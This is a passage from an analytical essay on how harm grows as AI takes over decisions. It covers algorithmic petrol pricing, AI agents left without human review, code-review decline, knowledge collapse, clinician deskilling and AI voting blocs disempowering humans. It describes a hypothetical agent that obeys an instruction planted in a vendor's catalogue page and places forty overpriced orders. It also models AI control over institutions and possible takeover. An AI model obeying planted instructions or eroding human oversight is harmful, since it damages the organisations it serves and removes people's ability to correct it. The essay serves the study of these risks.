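Total harm across many small markets can rise smoothly with adoption even if each market has a sudden jump. Suppose a country has only two-station markets, stations adopt pricing software at random, and margins rise by 28 per cent, but only where both stations adopt. When 20 per cent of stations have the software, both have it in 4 per cent of markets, and the average rise across all markets is 1.1 per cent. At 40 per cent, the average rise is 4.5 per cent. Doubling the share of stations with software quadruples the harm, so the curve is quadratic.

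But adoption isn't random if brands drive it. Suppose every market has one station from each of Germany's two largest brands, Aral and Shell. If Aral equips all its stations and Shell none, half the country's stations have software and margins haven't risen anywhere. Each Shell station that then adopts it raises margins in its own market by the full 28 per cent. With half of all stations equipped, random adoption would raise margins by an average of 7 per cent, and adoption by both stations in half the markets would raise them by an average of 14 per cent. The marginal harm therefore depends on both the AI share and whether software already makes the decisions that affect each other.

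Petrol stations are an unusually simple case, because two neighbouring stations compete for the same drivers every day. A bank's loan decisions and a hospital's referrals may hardly affect each other, or may interact only through the courts and regulators that oversee both. Higher margins also mostly move money from drivers to station owners, which is a different kind of harm from people losing the ability to challenge decisions.

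The German estimates also describe only one set of market rules, and Germany changed its petrol pricing rules on 1 April 2026. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that petrol margins then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, more than the 3.2 cents that the 2021 draft attributed to joint adoption. The effect later weakened, and diesel margins showed no significant change.

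## AI agents acting without human review

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders or changing code, as well as answering questions. An organisation that uses one can have a person check each action or let some proceed unchecked. As with the petrol stations, the harm from delegating one more decision may depend on how many others are already delegated, because an error can spread through actions that nobody reviews.

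*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose AI agent reorders supplies on its own. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

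### The cost of leaving actions unreviewed

The book turns this trade-off into a model of the cost per action:

$$T(a)=c(1-a)+ha(1+\beta a)$$

Here $a$ is the share of actions that nobody reviews, and $c$ is the cost of reviewing an action. The base harm $h$ is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when people review all the others, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions.

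The second term is the total harm. Dividing it by $a$ gives the average harm per unreviewed action, $h(1+\beta a)$, and differentiating it gives the marginal harm, $h(1+2\beta a)$. With $\beta=1.5$, raising the share of unreviewed actions from one fifth to four fifths raises the average harm from $1.3h$ to $2.2h$ and the marginal harm from $1.6h$ to $3.4h$.

Marginal harm exceeds average harm here for the same reason as on a congested road. An unreviewed action can pick up errors from other unreviewed actions and pass its own errors to them. Average harm counts only the first effect, while marginal harm counts both. A department that pays only for losses on its own actions would therefore leave too many unreviewed.

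Skipping a review saves money as long as the marginal harm is below the cost of the review. The cheapest share is where the two are equal:

$$a^*=\frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

The table assumes that a review costs $10, the base harm is $5 and $\beta$ is 1.5.

| Share unreviewed | Average harm per unreviewed action | Marginal harm | Total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $5.00 | $10.00 |
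| 20 per cent | $6.50 | $8.00 | $9.30 |
| 33 per cent | $7.50 | $10.00 | $9.17 |
| 67 per cent | $10.00 | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| 80 per cent | $11.00 | $17.00 | $10.80 |
| All | $12.50 | $20.00 | $12.50 |

A manager who compared the review cost with the average harm would stop at 67 per cent, where letting the agent act without review saves nothing overall.

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.78 for a low-stakes agent, 0.08 for a medium-stakes one and zero for a high-stakes one. They describe the low-stakes agent's base harm as a third of the review cost, but 0.78 fits a ratio of 0.3, and an exact third gives 0.67. A small error in estimating harm can therefore change the best share by 11 percentage points. Their formula also makes full autonomy the best choice when the base harm is low enough, which with $\beta=1.5$ means a quarter of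 the review cost or less, although they write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread.

The model assumes that a review catches every error. If a $10 review prevents half the harm, it is worth doing only when the marginal harm exceeds $20. In the table the marginal harm never exceeds $20, so the cheapest policy would be to review nothing. An organisation with poor reviewers should improve its reviews before using this formula to decide how many to do.

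The authors offer the equation as a conceptual model and say that no one has estimated its parameters. Its convexity is therefore an assumption.

### How errors spread

The example of the manufacturer's agent suggests a steeper curve than the quadratic one. Suppose someone checks a random share of the agent's orders and stops it at the first bad one they find. With no checks, all forty bad orders go through. Checking 5 per cent of orders cuts the expected number to 17, checking 10 per cent to 9, and checking 20 per cent to 4. Going from 20 to 50 per cent prevents only 3 more. When an agent repeats one mistake, most of the harm comes from removing the last few checks.

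When errors pass along a chain of agents, by contrast, the marginal harm can fall with each agent added. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent loses 3 per cent of the user's intent that reaches it, five agents lose 14 per cent and ten lose 26 per cent. The second five lose slightly less than the first five because less of the intent reaches them.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how far errors spread by planting false information in teams of language-model agents that answered questions requiring several documents. They used three models in six team layouts. When all the agents that read the shared input received the false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

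The small drop is the better guide to $\beta$, because in that case the error had to spread from one agent to the rest, and it had little effect on the teams. The large drop came from a shared source, like the vendor's catalogue page. Checking one page that many actions depend on may therefore prevent more harm than checking many of the actions. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents were organised. With one model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh of agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

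Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nothing checked their work before the system combined it. Adding a central coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold. The coordinator was an AI agent, so some of the benefit of review may not require a person. But these figures measure errors on benchmark tasks, where trivial and ruinous mistakes can count equally, and the experiments did not vary the share of actions that people reviewed.

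### When reviewers run out of time

Harm can also curve upwards because reviewers have limited time, even if errors don't spread at all. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), *Queue & AI*, tasks arrive at random and wait for a human team, and a standard formula gives the average wait:

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot s$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the team's time in use, $s$ is the average time per task, and $v$ measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The table assumes an average review time of ten minutes and $v = 1$.

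| Reviewers' time in use | Average wait | Waiting that one more item adds for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90 per cent | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| 95 per cent | 3.2 hours | 66.5 hours |

In the earlier road example, one more car always added five times the average delay. Here, one more review adds 3 times the average delay when reviewers are at half capacity, 11 times at 90 per cent and 21 times at 95 per cent, and the multiple rises without limit as they approach full capacity. The cost of a review, which the previous model holds fixed, therefore rises steeply too.

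AI can reduce the average time people spend on each task and still lengthen the wait. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 to 51 minutes, but some errors escape review and later need long repairs. If a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

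Suppose an organisation's reviewers can check 80 actions a day. If the number of actions grows beyond that and the organisation won't let the review queue grow, a larger share of actions must go unreviewed.

| Actions per day | Share unreviewed | Total harm if errors don't spread | Total harm with $\beta=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 per cent | $20h$ | $26h$ |
| 200 | 60 per cent | $120h$ | $228h$ |
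| 400 | 80 per cent | $320h$ | $704h$ |

Doubling the number of actions from 100 to 200 multiplies harm by six without any spread of errors and by almost nine with it.

Reviewers may also skip checks on their own initiative. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who weighs the delay to other tasks should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

$$\frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

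where $\theta$ is the cost of the delay, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking finds errors, and $K$ is the loss from an error that escapes. In their example, the threshold rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent when risky drafts become more common, because the extra checking congests the queue. A draft with a one in four chance of error gets a check in the first case and none in the second.

Harm is convex for another reason if reviewers can tell which drafts are risky and skip the safest ones first. Each further draft they skip is then riskier than the ones before. For example, if the drafts' chances of error are spread evenly between zero and 20 per cent and each error costs $100, the marginal harm is always twice the average, even when $\beta$ is zero.

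Individual workers may not cut back on checking AI output gradually. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. A tiny difference in how well she can check AI output can change her choice. She may stop checking even when the institution would prefer that she continue, because she bears the effort but not the whole loss from an error. Across many workers with different abilities, these jumps could add up to a smooth curve, as the jumps in separate petrol markets did.

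Some proposals are meant to keep the unreviewed share from rising unnoticed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) caps reviewers' total time and lets the excess work wait. If the cap is 100 hours a week and 120 hours of work arrive each week, the backlog after ten weeks would be 200 hours, or two weeks of reviewing. The cap protects the quality of each review, but the delay grows as long as the excess continues. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds a set limit. It would still let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

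### What happened at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their level in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI.

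Reviewing did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| An automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

The share of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of changes also grew, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

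The available measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is a rough test for extra repair work. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although a footnote shows it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is a poor measure of harm, because the reviews that decide what gets merged had also changed.

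These results don't fit the unreviewed-share model well if human review is what prevents harm. When the unreviewed share rises from 11 to 32 per cent, harm per pull request should become 3.7 times as high with $\beta=1.5$, and 2.9 times as high even if errors don't spread. Both versions predict a large increase, so the flat figures can't show whether the curve is straight or convex.

One possible explanation is that the automated reviews caught what people would have caught. Many of the human reviews may also never have caught much. Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment. If those approvals prevented nothing, the unreviewed share rose from 61 to 79 per cent, and the predicted increase in harm is only 30 per cent without spread and 48 per cent with $\beta=1.5$. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

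These measures may also miss some kinds of harm. He and colleagues had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so having fewer people read the code could even lower the number of reversals. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at this company, but weak evidence about slow damage. It followed a single firm with generous AI budgets, and the firm's volume of code, AI models and review methods all changed at the same time.

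The study supports the prediction about queues more strongly. At the peak in 2025, nine in ten merged pull requests were finished within about 66 hours, and that time then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company shortened its overall delays by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

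Human attention seems to be declining elsewhere too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This rate measures attention rather than harm. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI laboratories and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, development of that work would stop.

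### How an organisation could measure its own curve

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest logging an agent's actions for a week, recording which ones people reviewed and which did harm, and estimating $h$ and $\beta$ from the log. If the unreviewed share $a$ stays the same all week, the log gives only one average, which isn't enough to estimate both parameters unless someone traces how each error spread. If the model is right, average harm is linear in $a$, so measuring it at two different shares would be enough. If it were $13 per unreviewed action at a share of 20 per cent and $22 at 80 per cent, $h$ would be $10 and $\beta$ would be 1.5. These values imply a marginal harm of $34 at 80 per cent.

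The organisation would have to choose at random which actions to review. Otherwise a higher share of unreviewed actions might look worse only because reviewers had started skipping riskier work. The organisation could alternate between two review rates, much as Google Maps alternated between two ways of choosing routes, and limit the experiment to low-stakes actions so that it did little damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends planting known errors among the items for approval, which would show how many errors the reviewers miss. Alternating weekly would not detect harm that takes years to build, such as reviewers losing the skill to check the work.

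## Shared knowledge when people rely on AI advice

A programmer who traces a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts an explanation online, other programmers can use it. If an AI system gives her the fix, she is no worse off, but nobody writes the explanation. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which such losses can add up until a society loses the general knowledge that makes AI advice useful.

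The model varies the accuracy of AI advice, not the share of decisions that AI makes. Everyone in it receives equally accurate advice and still makes their own decisions, so applying the model to decisions delegated to AI takes an extra step.

### Private effort and public knowledge

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Each person makes a prediction about both. The precision of a prediction is one divided by the variance of its error. $X$ is the precision of general knowledge, which the whole community shares, and $Y$ is the precision of one person's specific knowledge. $G$ is the chance that a prediction of a given precision is close enough to the truth.

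Each period, a new generation chooses how much effort $e$ to put into learning. In the simplest version, a person's payoff is

$$G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha},\qquad Y=\sigma^{-2}+\lambda_I e+\tau_A$$

The first term is the chance that both predictions are right. Both are needed because a doctor who knows all of a patient's symptoms but nothing about the disease can't help. The second term is the disutility of effort. People's specific knowledge comes from what they already know ($\sigma^{-2}$), their own effort, and AI advice with accuracy $\tau_A$.

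Effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits:

$$X_{t+1}=\left[\left(X_t+\lambda_G I e_t\right)^{-1}+\Sigma^2\right]^{-1}$$

$I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. The constants $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ convert effort into precision. One person's contribution to $X$ is too small to benefit her, so she ignores it, much as a driver ignores the delay she causes others. She increases her effort until its private gain equals its cost:

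$$G(X)\,\lambda_I\,g(Y)=e^{\alpha-1}$$

Here $g$ is the slope of $G$, and $G$ gets flatter as precision rises. More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, but better AI advice makes it less so, because extra precision matters less to someone who already has good advice. Better advice therefore reduces effort, so the next generation inherits less general knowledge and has even less reason to learn.

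### Two stable outcomes and a tipping point

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort rises when its payoff rises by one per cent. In the model, this is $\varepsilon=1/(\alpha-1)$. When the stock of knowledge $X$ is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to $X^2$, but people choose effort proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the effort needed as $X$ falls, so a small stock falls to zero. A large stock may still sustain itself, with a tipping point between the two outcomes.

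If $\varepsilon$ is below 4, any positive stock moves to a single stable level, although better AI still lowers that level. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10 per cent cut in the payoff from learning reduces effort by about 34 per cent.

The table gives the solutions to these equations for an invented community of 33 million people with an elasticity of 8, $\Sigma^2=0.1$ and $\sigma^{-2}=\lambda_I=\lambda_G=1$. The last column applies if the community starts above the tipping point.

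| AI accuracy $\tau_A$ | Tipping point | High stable stock | Good decisions in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 9.75 | 68.1 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 8.27 | 74.3 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 6.05 | 76.8 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 4.72 | 77.0 per cent |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 75.0 per cent |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 2.25 | 70.5 per cent |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0 |

More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so knowledge collapses from a wider range of starting stocks. It also lowers the high stable stock, until the tipping point and the stable stock meet at an accuracy of about 0.76. Above that accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting stock.

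As the AI becomes more accurate, the share of good decisions rises at first because the advice helps directly. It peaks at an accuracy of about 0.57, then falls as the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak, given a mild condition on what people know without AI, though the peak may be at zero accuracy. When the elasticity is below 4, welfare still has a peak, but it declines smoothly afterward instead of dropping suddenly.

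The best accuracy can be so close to the threshold for collapse that a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error. In very large communities, it approaches $1/\alpha$ of that threshold. An elasticity above 4 means that $\alpha$ is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then at least 80 per cent of the threshold.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of AI advice, with a temporary moratorium first if the stock of knowledge is already too low. A moratorium could help because, as the table shows, a stock of 0.5 would shrink to zero at an accuracy of 0.7 but recover with no AI advice. Knowledge therefore shows hysteresis, as phosphorus does in a shallow lake. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this remedy politically infeasible. They prefer better ways to pool validated human knowledge, which always raises welfare in the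 model.

### One more person who stops learning

To apply the model to the share of people who rely on AI, suppose AI accuracy stays at 0.7 and some people and their successors stop learning altogether. Everyone still receives the same AI advice and makes one decision per period. The last column below gives the long-run harm to the community when one more person stops learning.

| People who have already stopped | Stable stock of knowledge | Good decisions lost per period if one more stops |
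|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 per cent | 2.96 | 0.13 |
| 20 per cent | 2.60 | 0.23 |
| 30 per cent | 2.04 | 0.76 |
| More than 32 per cent | 0 | 0 |

When 30 per cent of people have stopped, one more person stopping does about eight times as much harm as the first did. The average harm per person who has stopped is only 0.22 good decisions lost per period, so a charge based on the average would be less than a third of the marginal harm. Above about 32 per cent, knowledge is already falling towards zero, so one more person makes no lasting difference.

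That 32 per cent depends heavily on the accuracy of the advice. Collapse would require 64 per cent of people to stop learning if the accuracy were 0.6, and 99.5 per cent if there were no AI advice. The harm from one person's reliance on AI therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and how many others rely on it.

These figures apply when the stock has settled at its high level. Suppose instead that nobody has stopped learning, but past neglect has left the stock somewhere within 0.1 of the tipping point of 0.81, with every position equally likely. If one person then stops permanently, the tipping point rises very slightly. The chance that this causes a collapse is about 1 in 8 million, but a collapse would reduce the number of good decisions by almost 25 million per period. The expected loss is about 3.2 good decisions per period, 35 times the loss at the high stock. If the stock were known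 to be within 0.01 of the tipping point, the expected loss would be about ten times as large.

These figures are too high for a single delegated decision, because someone who delegates one decision usually keeps learning from their other decisions. The figures also depend on invented settings. Only the pattern carries over: marginal harm rises as the stock approaches the tipping point and vanishes once collapse is certain.

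### What happened on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly ask and answer questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity there with activity on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to the other sites. In the version published in 2024, they estimated the fall at about a quarter within six months, according to Kallel and El Louadi.

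The comparison sites matter because Stack Overflow might have been declining anyway. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell by 22 per cent, from 543,533 to 425,391, but a before-and-after count can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other trends.

The loss of knowledge may not be proportional to the drop in posts. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), which covers questions from 2020 to 2025, finds that the decline was concentrated in easier topics and topics on which the site already had plenty of material. The remaining questions are harder and longer, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). If the least valuable questions disappear first, each further loss does more harm than the one before. But voting on posts hardly changed in the 2023 study, which suggests their average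 quality stayed about the same at first.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. Some of that knowledge could still reach other people, for instance through the training data of later AI models.

The fall is consistent with the first step of the model, in which AI reduces public contributions, but it is little evidence for or against a later collapse, because the early decline would look much the same either way. In the invented community, suppose AI arrives when the stock is 9.75. After three periods the stock is 3.6 if the accuracy is 0.75, and 3.3 if it is 0.8. The stock later settles at 2.25 in the first case and falls to zero in the second.

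Nobody has measured the elasticity that separates these outcomes. If programmers' learning effort fell by a quarter, as their questions did, an elasticity above 4 would mean that ChatGPT had cut the payoff from learning by less than 7 per cent. That cut seems small for programmers who used it heavily, though many may not have used it in those months. The number of questions is also only a rough measure of effort. The elasticity probably differs between fields. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) predicts less risk in professions with mandatory training, where people can't easily stop learning.

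### Whether doctors lose skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. In the model, by contrast, people learn less but never lose a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

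| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

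Doctors found adenomas in 24.0 per cent of all examinations after AI was introduced, compared with 28.4 per cent before. This could mean that AI made detection worse overall, but the rate would also have fallen in both groups if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations almost doubled, and the heavier workload could also have affected detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

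A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
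|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Some less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

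The Polish and Norwegian studies didn't vary how often doctors used AI, so they can't show whether the harm from one more AI-assisted examination rises or falls. If skill returns quickly, as the Norwegian results suggest, an individual doctor's loss of skill may show little hysteresis. Quick recovery wouldn't help later doctors who had never acquired the skill.

### Overlapping generations and AI that creates knowledge

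Each generation in the model lives for one period, and its members are all alike. Real generations overlap, so older experts can go on teaching and contributing for decades after AI arrives. This would slow any decline in shared knowledge and give people time to notice it. People who expect a long career also have more reason to learn than people in the model, because what they learn today will help them with later decisions. Shared knowledge could still decline, though, if new entrants keep learning less than the experts they replace.

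A more serious objection is that AI can create general knowledge itself. In the basic model, only human effort does so. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection with an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ each period through synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate themselves:

$$X_{t+1}=\left[\left(X_t+\lambda_G I e_t+\tau_{\text{syn}}\right)^{-1}+\Sigma^2\right]^{-1}$$

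Knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers the stable stock. Even a small contribution can make a large difference. In the invented community with an advice accuracy of 0.8, suppose $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ is 0.1, which is less than a three-thousandth of what people would contribute each period without AI. The stock then stays at 1.9 instead of falling to zero, and about 68 per cent of decisions are good, the same as with no AI.

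A group of people who learn regardless of the payoff, out of curiosity or professional duty, would have the same effect in the equation. Total collapse therefore requires almost every other source of knowledge to disappear, though a large decline does not.

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. In fields without such checks, AI systems that train on their own output can get worse. The extension also keeps $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ fixed as AI advice becomes more accurate. If better AI discovered much more, general knowledge could grow even while people learned less.

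Acemoglu and colleagues also consider the case where more accurate AI is better at pooling human knowledge. The stock of shared knowledge still vanishes when AI is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to offset the fall in human effort. With an elasticity of 8, preventing this would require the effective size of the community to grow about 55-fold for each one-unit increase in accuracy.

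## Voting bodies and institutions with a growing AI share

A society could keep all its shared knowledge and still lose control of its decisions if AI systems held enough votes in the bodies that make those decisions. This loss is convenient to study in voting bodies because their rules determine how much each additional seat matters. The calculation is much harder for a whole economy or state, where people's influence also comes from their work, taxes and spending.

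### RAND's model of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. In a body of 101 members that decides by majority, every group of 51 is a minimal decisive coalition.

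Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people lose influence. The simplest is that fewer people take part. If an agency replaces a panel of 101 officials with a panel of 11, a majority needs 6 people instead of 51. The second is that AI systems can join the deciding group, so a majority stays the same size but includes some AI members. The third is that AI can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

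An AI system that controls the agenda can fully determine the outcome even when its share of the votes is zero. Suppose 101 people must choose between A, B and C. Thirty-four rank the options A, B, C, another 34 rank them B, C, A, and 33 rank them C, A, B. In a series of two-way votes, A beats B by 67 to 34, B beats C by 68 to 33, and C beats A by 67 to 34. An AI system that only schedules the votes can therefore make any option win by holding it back for the final round.

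In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Each member has a veto, and nobody outside the coalition has any say. The simplest case is a dictator. An absolute monarchy would meet this definition without any AI, so anyone using it to track AI's influence has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many members it has.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to take back control once AI systems had it. The systems would have to decide to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

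*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. A rule is self-maintaining if no rival could win a vote held under it. In one version of the model, only dictatorship is self-maintaining, because members can vote out any other rule but a dictator has to agree to any change. This supports the idea that the end state would be hard to leave, though it doesn't show that groups drift towards it.

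Moon and Boudreaux expect their metrics to help detect nonlinear acceleration in the loss of human agency, but the shape of the curve can depend on the choice of summary statistic. Suppose a body of 101 replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time. The average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls in a straight line, by about half a person per seat. The share of minimal coalitions with only human members falls to about half with the first AI seat, 3 per cent with the fifth and 0.05 per cent with the tenth. Neither measure depends on how the AI systems vote.

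### A body of 101 seats

How the AI systems vote makes a large difference to how often they get their way. Consider an invented body of 101 seats that decides by majority. AI systems hold $k$ seats and always vote together, as a bloc. The humans in the other seats vote yes or no at random, independently of each other. If $B$ is the number of humans who vote yes, the bloc's chance of winning minus its chance of losing is

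$$P(k)=\Pr(51-k\le B\le 50)$$

When $B$ is in this range, the bloc decides the outcome. Otherwise the humans' votes settle it, and the bloc is on the winning side half the time, so those wins and losses cancel. $P(k)$ is therefore also the chance that the bloc is decisive.

For up to 50 AI seats, giving the bloc one more seat adds

$$P(k+1)-P(k)=\binom{100-k}{50}\frac{1}{2^{100-k}}$$

This is exactly the chance that the human who gives up the seat would have cast the deciding vote. The last column of the table instead shows the share of the remaining humans who must agree to outvote the bloc.

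| AI seats | Chance of winning minus chance of losing | Added by the next AI seat | Humans who must agree to outvote the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.080 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 51 per cent |
| 5 | 0.390 | 0.072 | 53 per cent |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.048 | 56 per cent |
| 20 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 63 per cent |
| 30 | almost 1 | 0.0001 | 72 per cent |
| 40 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 84 per cent |
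| 50 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 100 per cent |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | impossible |

If harm is measured by how much more often the bloc wins than loses, it is concave, and the early seats add the most harm. At 20 seats the average harm per seat is 0.049, more than six times the harm added by the next seat. The single AI system in the second row has no more power than any member of an all-human body. But as the bloc grows, humans lose influence both by giving up seats and in the seats they keep. With 20 AI seats, each remaining human has a 0.7 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, down from 8 per cent, so giving up one more seat takes little further influence from humans. The body then goes against the majority of its 81 human members on 49 per cent of motions, almost as often as if it ignored them.

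*Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) found the same pattern in a legislature of 100 seats. A bloc's power came very close to 1 long before it had a majority, and members outside it had almost no power once it had more than about 20 seats. The blocs in the paper decide how to vote by an internal majority, so a person who joins one keeps some say. When the legislature had only one large bloc, its members had far more power than people outside it, which would give outsiders a reason to join. A person who hands her seat to an AI system that votes with the bloc has no internal vote, so she gains nothing from the bloc's power unless it happens to vote the way she would.

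The result changes if harm means losing the ability to overrule the AI systems. With 50 AI seats, the 51 humans could still vote together to remove all the AI systems, but with 51 AI seats, the remaining 50 humans could not remove any. On this measure the 51st AI seat does all the harm. It also brings the body to RAND's end state, because the AI bloc is now the only minimal coalition. The change is an extreme case of hysteresis, since people can't reverse it by their own votes.

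Unanimity is hard to achieve, so one might instead measure how difficult it is to overrule the bloc, which gives the convex curve in the last column of the table. Going from 10 to 20 AI seats raises the share of humans who must agree by 7 percentage points, and going from 40 to 50 raises it by 16.

Which of these measures to use depends on the harm in question. For everyday decisions that go against what people want, the bloc's winning margin is the most relevant. For the risk of permanent disempowerment, the ability to overrule matters more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this distinction, noting that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. People who have little influence at one moment are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic way to regain it.

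### Whether the AI systems vote alike

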